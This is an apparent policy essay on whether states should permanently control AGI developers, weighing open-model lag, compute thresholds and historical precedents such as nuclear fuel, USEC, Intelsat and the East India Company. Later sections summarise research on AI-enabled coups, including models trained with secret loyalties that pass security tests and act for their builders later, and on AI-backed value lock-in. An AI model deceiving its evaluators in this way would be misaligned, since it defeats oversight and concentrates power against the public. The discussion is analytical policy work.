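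The danger lasts only if the capabilities that are decisive this year are still decisive in ten years, and recent experience suggests that most AI capabilities become ordinary quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares closed models, which people can use only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on its index of overall capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that pattern held, anyone could download an equivalent of the best closed model about four months after a government seized it.

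Other measurements put the gap somewhat wider:

- Interconnects, an AI newsletter, puts it at roughly three to seven months since the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, using Epoch's index.
- AISI found in July that leading open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, gives six to seven months for hacking in October.

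All of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the open model GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. But even if the true gap were twice Epoch's estimate, it would be eight months, which is far from permanent.

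A better reply is that the lag is an average across many skills, and no one can measure it for a decisive capability because no one has one yet. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability. Another is that the lag depends on what companies decide to publish. It might become much longer if governments controlled every leading developer and forbade the release of weights. They would have to control the Chinese developers too, since companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make many of the strongest open models. An American takeover would not reach them, which is one reason to make a body like MAGIC international.

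Some dangerous technologies become more dangerous when more people have them, which some critics overlook when they argue from how quickly technology changes. Reason recalls that politicians in the 2010s thought Facebook's dominance would last unless Washington intervened, and then teenagers left for other apps. This example shows that a company can lose its lead, but not that a dangerous technology becomes safe when more people have it.

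The moving frontier also makes it hard to say what permanent control would cover. A fixed list of the models the state held on the day of the takeover would be nearly useless, because people would soon be able to run equally capable models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Another option is to reserve everything above a fixed level of capability for the state forever. That level would start at the frontier, but ordinary software would eventually exceed it. The MAGIC proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, limits computing power as a stand-in for capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about 21 times that limit, and the model came out seven months before the proposal. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b,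 which it had trained with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter as many as GPT-4, but the newer model scores about 15 points higher on Epoch's index. Some of the improvement may come from training on larger models' answers, and the count leaves out the computation used to produce them.

Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and proposed lowering the threshold over time. GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b came out 29 months apart, and in that time the computing needed to reach at least GPT-4's level fell by a factor of about 4.3. If the threshold had to fall at the same rate to keep out the same capability, after ten years it would be about 1/400 of its original level. This is a crude extrapolation from two models, but the downward direction is hard to dispute. A monopoly that at first covered a handful of companies would expand to cover universities, small firms and eventually people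 at home, and enforcing it would mean monitoring a large share of the world's computers. If the threshold instead stayed fixed while the models below it improved, the state would give up permanent control of the capability.

A third possibility is for the state to control only the newest models and give up control of each one when others catch up. This is the most workable of the three, and it might be wise, because even a short lead could be long enough to do something irreversible. Similarly, AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare. But only the controlling institution would be permanent, because each capability would return to private hands after a few months or years, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

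### Whether a hand-back could be undone

If returning an AGI developer to its shareholders went badly, the government could presumably take the company over again, using whatever powers it had used before. The claim that nobody can undo such a return gets much of its plausibility from the case of published weights, which can't be recalled. But returning a company doesn't publish its weights, which would stay on the company's guarded servers.

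Defenders of permanent control answer that a company that had regained a decisive capability could refuse to give it up, and that a capability is decisive, by definition, if the state might be unable to take it back by force. They add that the weights could be stolen. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not protect its models against the full force of Chinese espionage without extensive help from American intelligence agencies. A theft would be as hard to undo as publication, and a sale would make theft more likely unless the government's security stayed in place.

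Both answers depend on how far ahead the model is when it is handed back. If the state returned a model that nobody else could match, a rebellious company or a thief would gain an enormous advantage. If the state waited until rivals had equivalent models and it had a newer one itself, the company could not overpower it and a thief would gain little. Premise 4 is therefore strongest against an early hand-back, and it supports waiting, perhaps for years, rather than never returning anything. It leaves open whether a government should give the risk of returning a model more weight than the risk that its own control becomes impossible to end.

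The exception is a capability that would do as much harm in the hands of one more holder, however many already had it.

### Capabilities that stay dangerous when others have them

One way to find these exceptions is to ask whether a capability would still be dangerous if everyone had it. A model that can plan a better military campaign than any rival is decisive only until rival states have one too. If every state had it, the balance of power would be roughly what it was before. This reason for state control therefore lasts only as long as the state's lead.

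Hacking is a mixed case. When attackers and defenders have the same model, defenders can find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, but they have to be quick. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The danger comes from the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, which software makers could shorten. Hacking tools may therefore stay dangerous for a long time, but not permanently.

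Capabilities that help people make biological weapons are the clearest candidates for permanent state control. Barnett and Scher think these weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, so they are pessimistic about protecting the world by investing in defensive technology. Giving everyone the same model wouldn't help much, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders then have to detect the disease, develop a vaccine or treatment and get it to billions of people. Laboratories and factories limit how fast much of this can happen. Each additional person or group with the capability adds to the risk, and nobody can take the knowledge back once it has spread.

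The argument for never allowing private possession holds up well for capabilities such as a recipe for a pandemic. The danger remains after rivals catch up, and a release can't be undone. The premise about owners hardly matters, since even a company with excellent public oversight shouldn't have such a recipe. But governments shouldn't have one either. Most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so here the prohibition should be permanent, and the state's role is to enforce it. If the state held the capability itself, there would be one more place it could leak from.

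This narrower case doesn't justify permanent state ownership of an AI company, or of models that lack the dangerous capability. How much it covers in practice depends on whether developers can remove dangerous biological skills from a general model, or prevent it from acquiring them. If they can, the permanent prohibition would apply to a few specialised models and datasets. If those skills can't be separated from general scientific ability, the prohibition would apply to every sufficiently capable model, and the narrow case for permanence would become nearly as broad as the original one.

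## Precedents: nuclear technology, satellites and the East India Company

Governments have had to separate the dangerous uses of a technology from the harmless ones before, most famously with uranium. They have sometimes, but not always, later returned part of what they controlled to private owners. Four precedents are relevant: American atomic energy, the American uranium-enrichment business, the satellite organisation Intelsat, and the East India Company. They can't settle what would happen to an AGI developer, but they show why governments have given up control, which the argument for permanent control leaves out.

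### The atomic monopoly, 1946 to 1964

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put almost the whole nuclear field under government control. A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb project and became the owner of all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that explode in a bomb. It would also own any produced later. Existing owners received "just compensation", which is more than Ackerman would give the owners of AI companies. Researchers and doctors could borrow small amounts, but never enough for a weapon. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

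Private companies could still mine uranium, though they needed a licence to sell the ore. They could not run nuclear power stations, because the act banned private facilities that made plutonium, and a reactor that runs on uranium makes some. The act exempted research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time.

Congress expected to change the law, writing in the first section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society and that legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". It also set a procedure for loosening control. Once a civilian use became practical, the Commission had to report on its likely effects to the president, who would send the report to Congress with his recommendations. The Commission could not license the use until Congress had been in session for 90 days after receiving the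 report. The Commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

Congress revised the law eight years later with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which let private companies own reactors under renewable licences of up to 40 years. The government kept ownership of the fuel, which Congress considered essential to national security, and companies paid to use it. Any plutonium their reactors made also belonged to the government, which paid for it at a price set by the Atomic Energy Commission. If Congress declared a war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, enter a plant, take back the material and order the plant to operate, but it had to pay for any damage.

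Ten years later the government also gave up ownership of the fuel. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's report for 1964, industry, the Commission and the responsible committee of Congress had discussed the idea informally for several years before the Commission sent Congress a bill in March 1963. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 26 August 1964, explaining in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) that government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Companies could own nuclear material from that day, and power companies had to own their reactor fuel after 30 June 1973.

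Money was a large part of the reason. The Commission calculated that without the change it might have had three or four billion dollars tied up in reactor fuel by 1980. It expected most power companies' costs to rise by 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, but thought competition and a new enrichment service would offset the increase in the 1970s. The government was also making more bomb material than it wanted, and Johnson cut production of plutonium and enriched uranium that same year.

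The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) let private companies own plutonium, which can be used in bombs. The government kept the power to decide who could have it and on what conditions, and Congress added a clause to make clear that the change did not reduce the Atomic Energy Commission's authority to regulate the material.

It is a little surprising that the Commission proposed ending its own monopoly, but doing so didn't require it to abolish itself. It gave up ownership and kept its licensing powers, its laboratories, the weapons programme and the enrichment plants, and officials may be fairly willing to give up property when they keep their authority.

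### Weapons plants that companies run

The United States government has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 both made it a crime to make or acquire one without the Atomic Energy Commission's authority, and the Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons programme, still runs it 80 years after the first act.

Private organisations, however, have built US nuclear weapons all along. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) describes eight laboratories, factories and test sites that the government owns and contractors operate. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, and a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research institute Battelle runs Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first bombs. The Department of Energy (2025) counted about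 65,500 contractor workers, most of them at these sites, supervised by around 2,000 federal employees.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the arrangement in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). The government committed about $18 billion to these contracts in the 2023 fiscal year. It reimburses the contractors' costs and pays them a fee. A contract usually runs for five years and can last up to ten, and the nuclear agency has extended some without competition. Officials told GAO in 2016 that few contractors could do the work. GAO has kept the department's contract management on a list of high-risk federal programmes since 1990, because weak supervision left it open to waste and fraud.

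"Never return to private hands" therefore needs a more precise definition than its supporters usually give it. Private employees handle American warheads every day, but the government owns the warheads, controls the secret information about them, and decides how many to build and whether to use them. A government could do the same with AGI by taking ownership of the weights and paying OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff to keep training models. The companies could not sell those models to anyone else, but they would still know far more about them than their government supervisors and would be hard to replace. Their shareholders might also earn good returns, since contractors with few rivals and reimbursed costs take little risk.

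### The sale of uranium enrichment

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most reactor fuel, or to around 90 per cent for a bomb, and a plant built for one purpose can in principle be adapted to the other. The US government built its enrichment plants to make bombs and later sold enrichment services to power companies. In 1992 Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that began operating in 1993 and leased the Department of Energy's plants at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio.

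USEC also got a diplomatic job, carrying out a 1993 agreement for the United States to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* put the quantity at enough for more than 20,000 weapons and the price at an estimated $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium into reactor fuel, which USEC would buy and resell to power companies. The deal gave Russia hard currency and put uranium that thieves might have stolen into power stations.

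The government sold USEC to investors in July 1998. According to GAO, the Treasury received about $1.9 billion.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, had objected to the plan inside the administration. He argued that the government wanted as much Russian uranium as possible, as quickly as possible, but a private enrichment company makes its money by enriching uranium, and every Russian shipment replaces some of its output. Its shareholders would be better off if the deal slowed down or collapsed. The terms made this conflict worse. According to the Arms Control Association, USEC had to pay Russia more than the market price for enrichment.

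Spurgeon Keeny (1998), in *Putting National Security First*, wrote that the sale had left the deal's future "in serious jeopardy". On 2 September, weeks after the sale, President Boris Yeltsin told Clinton that he was about to announce the deal's end. The deal survived, but by October 2000 USEC's shares had lost more than 60 per cent of their value. A few months later Government Executive (2001) reported that USEC was threatening to give up its role as the government's agent. By then almost half of the fuel the company sold each year came from Russia, and it was unclear whether the government could find a replacement for USEC.

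The administration had anticipated the conflict and tried to manage it. An executive order, printed alongside the privatization law in the U.S. Code (2014), set up an Enrichment Oversight Committee whose first objective was full implementation of the Russian agreement. Its members came from the National Security Council and the Energy and State departments. In December 2000 GAO criticized the administration for failing to monitor USEC adequately. A committee of senior officials with other jobs may not have been the best way to monitor a company's purchasing.

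The agreement still ran to its end in 2013, and Columbia University's *Gerald W. Grandey Oral History*, an interview with one of the uranium executives involved, puts the total at more than 20,000 weapons' worth, as planned. USEC, however, stopped enriching uranium at Paducah, its last working plant, in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged later that year as Centrus Energy. For a while the United States had no American-owned commercial enrichment plant. That mattered to the military because uranium enriched with foreign technology usually comes with a promise to use it peacefully.

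Privatization was only partly to blame. USEC's plants used an old process that needed far more electricity than its European competitors' centrifuges, so a government company would have lost money too. But a government could have kept paying for a plant it thought it might need, while USEC's shareholders had no reason to.

People who argue for permanent control mostly worry that a company will turn a decisive capability against the state or let it be stolen. USEC did neither. It was an ordinary company whose security duty cost it money, and it behaved roughly as its shareholders would have wanted. An AI company could easily do the same. If a government sold a developer but still relied on it to search for flaws in the country's power grid, or to hold back its best hacking model, the company would have a reason every quarter to do less of either. The sale price was also small compared with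 what depended on the company. The Treasury received $1.9 billion, less than a sixth of the estimated value of the Russian deal alone.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites, and it chose to share them through an international body instead of leaving them to its own companies. The International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium, later Intelsat, began with eleven countries under an interim agreement that Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) dates to 20 August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, the following year.

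The United States ran the satellite consortium at first, through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Other countries accepted this as a temporary arrangement. In 1971 members reached a permanent agreement that gave every country an equal voice in an assembly and barred any one of them from holding more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, according to *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, an entry in SNAC's archival database. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the interim members, together holding at least two-thirds of the investment shares, had accepted it, according to the United Nations' text.

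The "permanent" agreement governed Intelsat for 28 years. *Communication Breakdown*, a study of the privatization, attributes the agreement's end to private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables, which were competing hard with Intelsat by the late 1980s. In 2000 Congress required Intelsat to privatize. Congress had no authority over the other members, but it could bar Intelsat from the American market if the organisation refused. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its business to a holding company in Bermuda.

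A small part of the treaty body survived the sale. Now called ITSO, it has 149 member states and supervises the private company to make sure it keeps its promise to serve every country on equal terms. When the satellite operator SES bought Intelsat in July 2025, it took on this obligation and came under ITSO's supervision.

Intelsat is weak evidence about decisive capabilities. Nobody seized it from private owners, and its telephone and television services never threatened governments as nuclear weapons do. Countries that wanted military satellites built their own and kept them. Intelsat is better evidence of how shared control changes, and some proposals for an international AGI project copy it for that reason. Its founders signed an agreement they expected to replace, and the replacement reduced the power of the strongest member. That member then used access to its market to end the arrangement.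 ITSO's role at SES also shows that a duty to the public can survive two sales of a business, though this duty was easier to keep than USEC's.

### The East India Company

The East India Company began as a private company, but the state eventually took over its powers. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. By 1765 it was collecting taxes in Bengal, and at the start of the nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men, larger than the British army. No company in history has come closer to holding what AI writers call a decisive capability.

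Parliament took control of the East India Company slowly. In 1773, when the company was close to bankruptcy, Parliament lent it money with conditions attached. In 1784 it set up a board of ministers to supervise the company's government of India. The company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years, and Parliament used the renewals to reduce its privileges. In 1813 it opened most trade with India to other merchants, and in 1833 it ended the company's commercial business altogether. For its last 25 years in power, the company governed India without trading and paid its shareholders a dividend out of Indian taxes.

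In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament responded with the Government of India Act of 1858, which transferred the company's territories, army and powers to the Crown. The company objected in a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its officials, but did not resist by force. Shareholders kept receiving their dividend until Parliament wound the company up in 1874.

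After the Crown took over India from the East India Company in 1858, no company ever governed it again. The Crown's own control ended in 1947, when power passed to the new governments of India and Pakistan. Private owners therefore lost power permanently, even though the state that replaced them held it for 89 years, and the same could happen with AI.

This history counts somewhat against the fear that a company with overwhelming force could refuse to give it up. The East India Company had a larger army than the British state, yet it gave way to an act of Parliament. However, its directors lived in London, its officers were mostly British, and its right to exist came from a charter that Parliament could decline to renew. Ordering its soldiers to fight the British army would have meant asking British officers to commit treason. An AI company whose capability ran on computers would need the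 cooperation of fewer people, though it would still need some, and its data centres would be easy to find.

The Crown was not obviously a better ruler than the company. Public ownership made India's rulers more accountable to voters in Britain, but Indians had no vote in the Parliament that now governed them, and millions died in the famine of 1876 to 1878.

### What the cases have in common

| What the state controlled | Under state control | Years | Who had it next |
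|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | 1946 to the present | 80 | nobody |
| US reactor fuel | 1946 to 1964 | 18 | licensed companies |
| US uranium enrichment | 1946 to 1998 | 52 | USEC's shareholders |
| Intelsat's satellites | 1964 to 2001 | 37 | a private company |
| British India | 1858 to 1947 | 89 | the governments of India and Pakistan |

*The nuclear rows start with the 1946 act, although the army had run the bomb project since 1942. The reactor-fuel row ends when private ownership became legal, nine years before it became compulsory.*

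States tended to keep control of military force and give up civilian uses. The US government kept nuclear weapons but let companies take over reactors, fuel and satellites. Parliament opened the East India Company's trade with India to other merchants decades before it took over the Company's army, and neither the army nor the government of India ever returned to a private owner.

The line between the two was somewhat blurred. In 1964 the United States let companies own plutonium, and in 1998 it sold a business that used plants built to make bomb material, but kept the plants. More accurately, governments gave up materials and businesses one step short of a weapon, but kept the last step to themselves and required licences for the earlier ones.

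Safety doesn't seem to have driven most of the decisions. Nobody in the 1964 debate claimed that plutonium had become harmless. The Commission wanted to stop paying for reactor fuel, the Treasury wanted the proceeds from USEC, and Intelsat had lost its technical advantage. The record is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. A finance ministry that wants the money could sell an AGI developer before anyone has shown that the sale is safe, and AI revenue would make the temptation greater than any the Commission faced.

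These precedents also include no case of a state handing back a weapon that could overpower it, so the premise that such a hand-back could not be undone has never been tested.

The table has only five cases, and three of them come from one country's nuclear programme, so they aren't really independent. The selection is also far from random. People remember the enrichment sale because it went badly and the East India Company because it had an army, but uneventful returns to private control get little attention. For example, the US government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920, and few people outside transport history think about it now. Strong encryption might be a closer match for AI than any case in the table. The US government treated it as a munition until the 1990s, then mostly gave up because the software was already widely available.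 A different set of cases could make permanent control look either more common or less achievable.

### How far AGI fits

The comparison with nuclear technology is imperfect, because the same weights can serve both a hospital and a military hacking unit, whereas reactor fuel can't be used as a bomb. But every uranium reactor also makes plutonium, which can be used in weapons, and the 1954 Atomic Energy Act still let companies own reactors.

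They could do so because getting from a reactor to a bomb takes a lot of work. Someone has to remove the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid behind heavy shielding, separate the plutonium, and then build a weapon. The separation plant is large and expensive, and inspectors can measure the material and notice if some is missing. With an AI model, the corresponding step is removing its safeguards, which takes little equipment once a person has the weights. Nothing goes missing, because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place.

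For this reason, two features of the nuclear laws would be much less effective for AGI. One is the Commission's power to recapture material in an emergency, because the government could take back a company's copy of the weights and never learn whether another existed. The other is the exemption for facilities too small to make a bomb. A plutonium bomb takes a few kilograms of metal, about as much as in 1945, so a fixed limit on quantity still works, whereas a limit on computing power has to keep falling to have the same effect.

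Other features would transfer quite well. Congress wrote a route to private use into the first law and made the president renew his consent to weapons production every year. Under the 1954 arrangement, companies ran the reactors and the government owned the fuel. In a fairly close equivalent, a government could own the model weights, keep them on guarded computers and let companies build products on them.

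The 1964 step, in which companies took ownership of the nuclear material themselves, would be much harder to repeat with model weights. It relied on a licence that inspectors could enforce by weighing the material. With model weights, the government would have to trust a company's security against foreign spies and its own staff, and it could not tell afterwards whether that trust had been misplaced. It might still take the risk for a model that others had already matched. The American example is similar in that respect, because the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had the bomb by 1964, but this also makes it a poor guide to a capability that nobody else has.

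The other difference is timing. The US government took eight years to loosen its nuclear monopoly and 18 to give up its hold on nuclear fuel, and Intelsat's members argued for years over a change to their voting rules. Leading AI models have lately been overtaken within months. If a government took over AGI and moved at the Atomic Energy Commission's pace, it would still be drafting the licence for one generation of models when people could run better ones at home. The slow pace did let Congress see how each step worked before taking the next, and some of that benefit would be lost if the process sped up to keep pace with AI.

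## The argument from entrenched state power

Congress could loosen the American nuclear monopoly in 1954 and 1964 because officials and soldiers still obeyed the law, and nobody running the weapons programme could ignore it. Opponents of permanent state control over AGI fear that a legislature might not be able to loosen that control in the same way. Every ruler so far has needed large numbers of people to carry out orders, and those people have sometimes refused. If AI does their work, a ruler no longer needs their cooperation and may be able to ignore a vote to end state control.

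### People who can refuse

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, and a brigade of rebellious soldiers seized Berlin and announced a new German government. The elected ministers fled. Workers went on a general strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not give him money. He could not run the capital without its clerks, engineers and tram drivers, and he gave up within five days.

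Refusal doesn't always favour democracy. The night before Kapp's takeover, most of the generals the defence minister consulted declined to fight the rebels. Still, nobody has been able to run a modern country without the cooperation of many people, some of whom will balk at an obviously illegal order.

A ruler who meant to stay in power illegally would need soldiers and police to use force, officials to keep records and pay wages, and everyone else to keep working and paying the taxes that fund the state. AI would probably take over the office work first. Language models already read, sort and summarise documents, which is much of what a surveillance agency does once it has collected its data. Replacing soldiers and police would take longer, because it requires drones, robots and factories as well as software. A government could do without its taxpayers only if machines produced most of what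 the economy sells. Oil revenue already makes some governments a little less dependent on taxpayers, though political scientists disagree about how much it helps autocrats stay in power.

A ruler would need AI to replace only the people who would refuse illegal orders. Suppose, for illustration, that running a police state takes 100,000 people and only 5,000 of them would obey an openly illegal order. AI that did 95 per cent of the work would then be enough.

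Developers can also train AI models to refuse illegal orders, and such models might be harder to frighten or bribe than police officers. But officers decide individually, while copies of a model share the same weights and will mostly respond to an order in the same way. Whoever controls the training could therefore remove most of the refusals at once.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses of its model, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In both, AI would do work that analysts and soldiers might refuse to do. Because Anthropic was a separate company, the disagreement became public and went to court. If the government had owned it, officials could have changed the rules and retrained the model without telling anyone outside the government.

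Present systems fall well short of this. Data centres need technicians, power stations need crews, and the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan. People in all these places could still refuse to cooperate. They would have less influence over a ruler who already had the machines and needed to keep them running for only a few weeks.

### How AI could help someone seize power

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. They argue that a tiny group, or even one person, could use such AI to take over an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

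- Singular loyalty: a head of government or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that obey that person instead of the law.
- Secret loyalties: the people who build a model train it to serve them covertly. It passes its security tests, the army and other institutions deploy it, and it acts for its builders later.
- Exclusive access: a few officials or executives have superhuman help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking before anyone else does, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

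Singular loyalty is mainly a danger from the state, because a company has no army whose soldiers it could replace. Secret loyalties and exclusive access are dangers whether the state or a private company controls the models. A chief executive could arrange both, perhaps more easily than a government director whom a congressional committee questions every year. The risk of an AI-enabled coup therefore exists without state control, but state control would put the people who command the army in charge of the models too, giving the same few officials all three routes to one.

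Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the strongest systems among several parties and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A state monopoly makes both harder. Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup, so the argument depends on forecasts about AI and on what has made ordinary coups succeed or fail. Anyone who thinks AI will remain a tool that needs constant human help has little reason to accept the argument.

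### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines what would happen if Western governments merged AGI development into one project. It compares one project with several on racing, information security and the concentration of power. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and hold its conclusion loosely.

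A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain would be large. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow down several companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, leaving time to slow down later, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might speed up in response.

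The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could draw on the government's best defences. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. On balance, Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but that more people would want to steal them.

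They are most confident about power. A merger would concentrate it in three ways:

- It would remove the rival developers, who have both the expertise to recognise misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it.
- It would narrow public access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and cheaply, but a monopoly can keep its best model to itself.
- It would tie the technology more closely to the government. A president can pay only so much attention to each of five companies, but could work very closely with one.

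A merged project could have rules to offset all this, such as one requiring it to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to go back on. A company that stops selling its best model loses customers to a rival, but a monopoly that stops has only broken a rule, and the people responsible for enforcing it may be the ones who wanted it broken. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan for making the project respect its checks once it had enormous power.

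This contrast is slightly overstated, because competition also depends on policy. Antitrust officials have to stop rivals from merging, and a president can press several companies almost as easily as one. Five AI companies that all feared the same president would be a weaker check on his power than five that did not. But each company would have to give in separately, and any that held out could speak publicly about the pressure.

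Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power. They add that nobody should be very confident that it would be good. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could protect its weights against the best spies, if regulation failed to slow the companies, if China lacked the chips to respond, or if somebody designed a merged project with reliable checks.

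The most important item on the list is how to weigh the risk of dictatorship against the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Hadshar and Davidson put the second risk at under 10 per cent, and they acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a project that could stop to fix its models. This assumes that a merged project would stop, but Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a government which had merged its companies to beat China would find stopping politically harder.

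They also think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-supervised monopoly could be better than badly regulated competition, and they would rather improve both options than push for either.

### Rule that outlasts the ruler

Ordinary dictatorships end because dictators die, their successors want different things, their officials become corrupt or lose faith, and their enemies get stronger. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union lost power after 74 years despite its enormous secret police force. If an AI-backed regime decayed in the same way, state capture of AGI would be terrible but temporary.

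Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI could make decay avoidable. They use "lock-in" to mean a set of values keeping control of the future indefinitely. They claim that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without error, and to build institutions out of AI systems that competently pursue those values. A regime could store many identical digital copies of the description and correct any that became corrupted, as computers already do with ordinary files. Its AI officials wouldn't age or retire, and it could check each one against the stored original. They argue that such an institution would, with high probability, last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

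Whether lock-in could last trillions of years matters less than it seems to, because 500 years would be bad enough. Finnveden and colleagues also claim only that the technology would permit such lock-in, and the institution would need enough military and economic strength to defeat every outside threat. A state that had captured its own AI companies would still have rivals with AI of their own. Unless it overpowered them, or they all made similar arrangements, it could lose a war or fall behind like any other dictatorship.

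The values that become fixed needn't be cruel. A democratic majority could lock in its own opinions while sincerely believing they were correct. Most past majorities held some opinions that almost everyone now finds appalling.

### Political control without a coup

The free-market critics of state control mostly worry about more ordinary abuses. In an essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer calls full ownership "hard" nationalization and small equity stakes "soft" nationalization, and treats them as versions of the same mistake. He expects both to replace competition with favouritism, as companies work harder at pleasing officials than at making better models. He thinks this would end the United States' technological lead and threaten free speech.

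Thierer's best evidence comes from the Trump administration, which used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that a government with the same influence over an AI company could press it about what its models tell people. He also cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over comedians' jokes about Trump. Opportunities for this sort of pressure are increasing as the government takes stakes in more companies. Thierer counts a dozen direct stakes over the past year, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counts more than 20 since the administration began.

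Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, as warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Similarly, Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* borrows the language of AI safety to argue that the greatest danger is AI becoming aligned "with political power".

These organisations oppose state ownership of most things, so their opposition in this case is not much evidence in itself. The examples also support a slightly different conclusion from Thierer's. Private ownership didn't protect broadcasters from Carr, because they need licences. Thierer would prefer "generally applicable regulations" to public ownership, but requiring a licence to release AI models could give officials the same power over developers. The danger seems to come from officials being able to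 punish a particular company at their own discretion, which they can do whether or not the state owns shares in it.

Thierer also gives an example of entrenched control that ended. The Civil Aeronautics Board set American airline routes and fares for about four decades, and in his account it came to protect the airlines from competition. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn, who had written in 1971 that regulators tend to confuse the public's interest with that of existing companies. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and he worked with other Democrats to dismantle it. They could do this because the airlines could not stop Congress from voting or make its vote meaningless. An agency that had taken control of the most capable AI might be able to do both.

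Speech connects Thierer's milder worry with the more extreme one about coups, because a ruler who can influence what most people read may never need to break the law to entrench their power. Some voters would need little persuading, since 64 per cent of respondents in a 24-country survey that Forethought cites in later work approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an international AGI project.

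### The danger from the companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is among those who say private developers are not harmless, which makes the argument against permanent state control harder to win. But according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and singled out China, which he described as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

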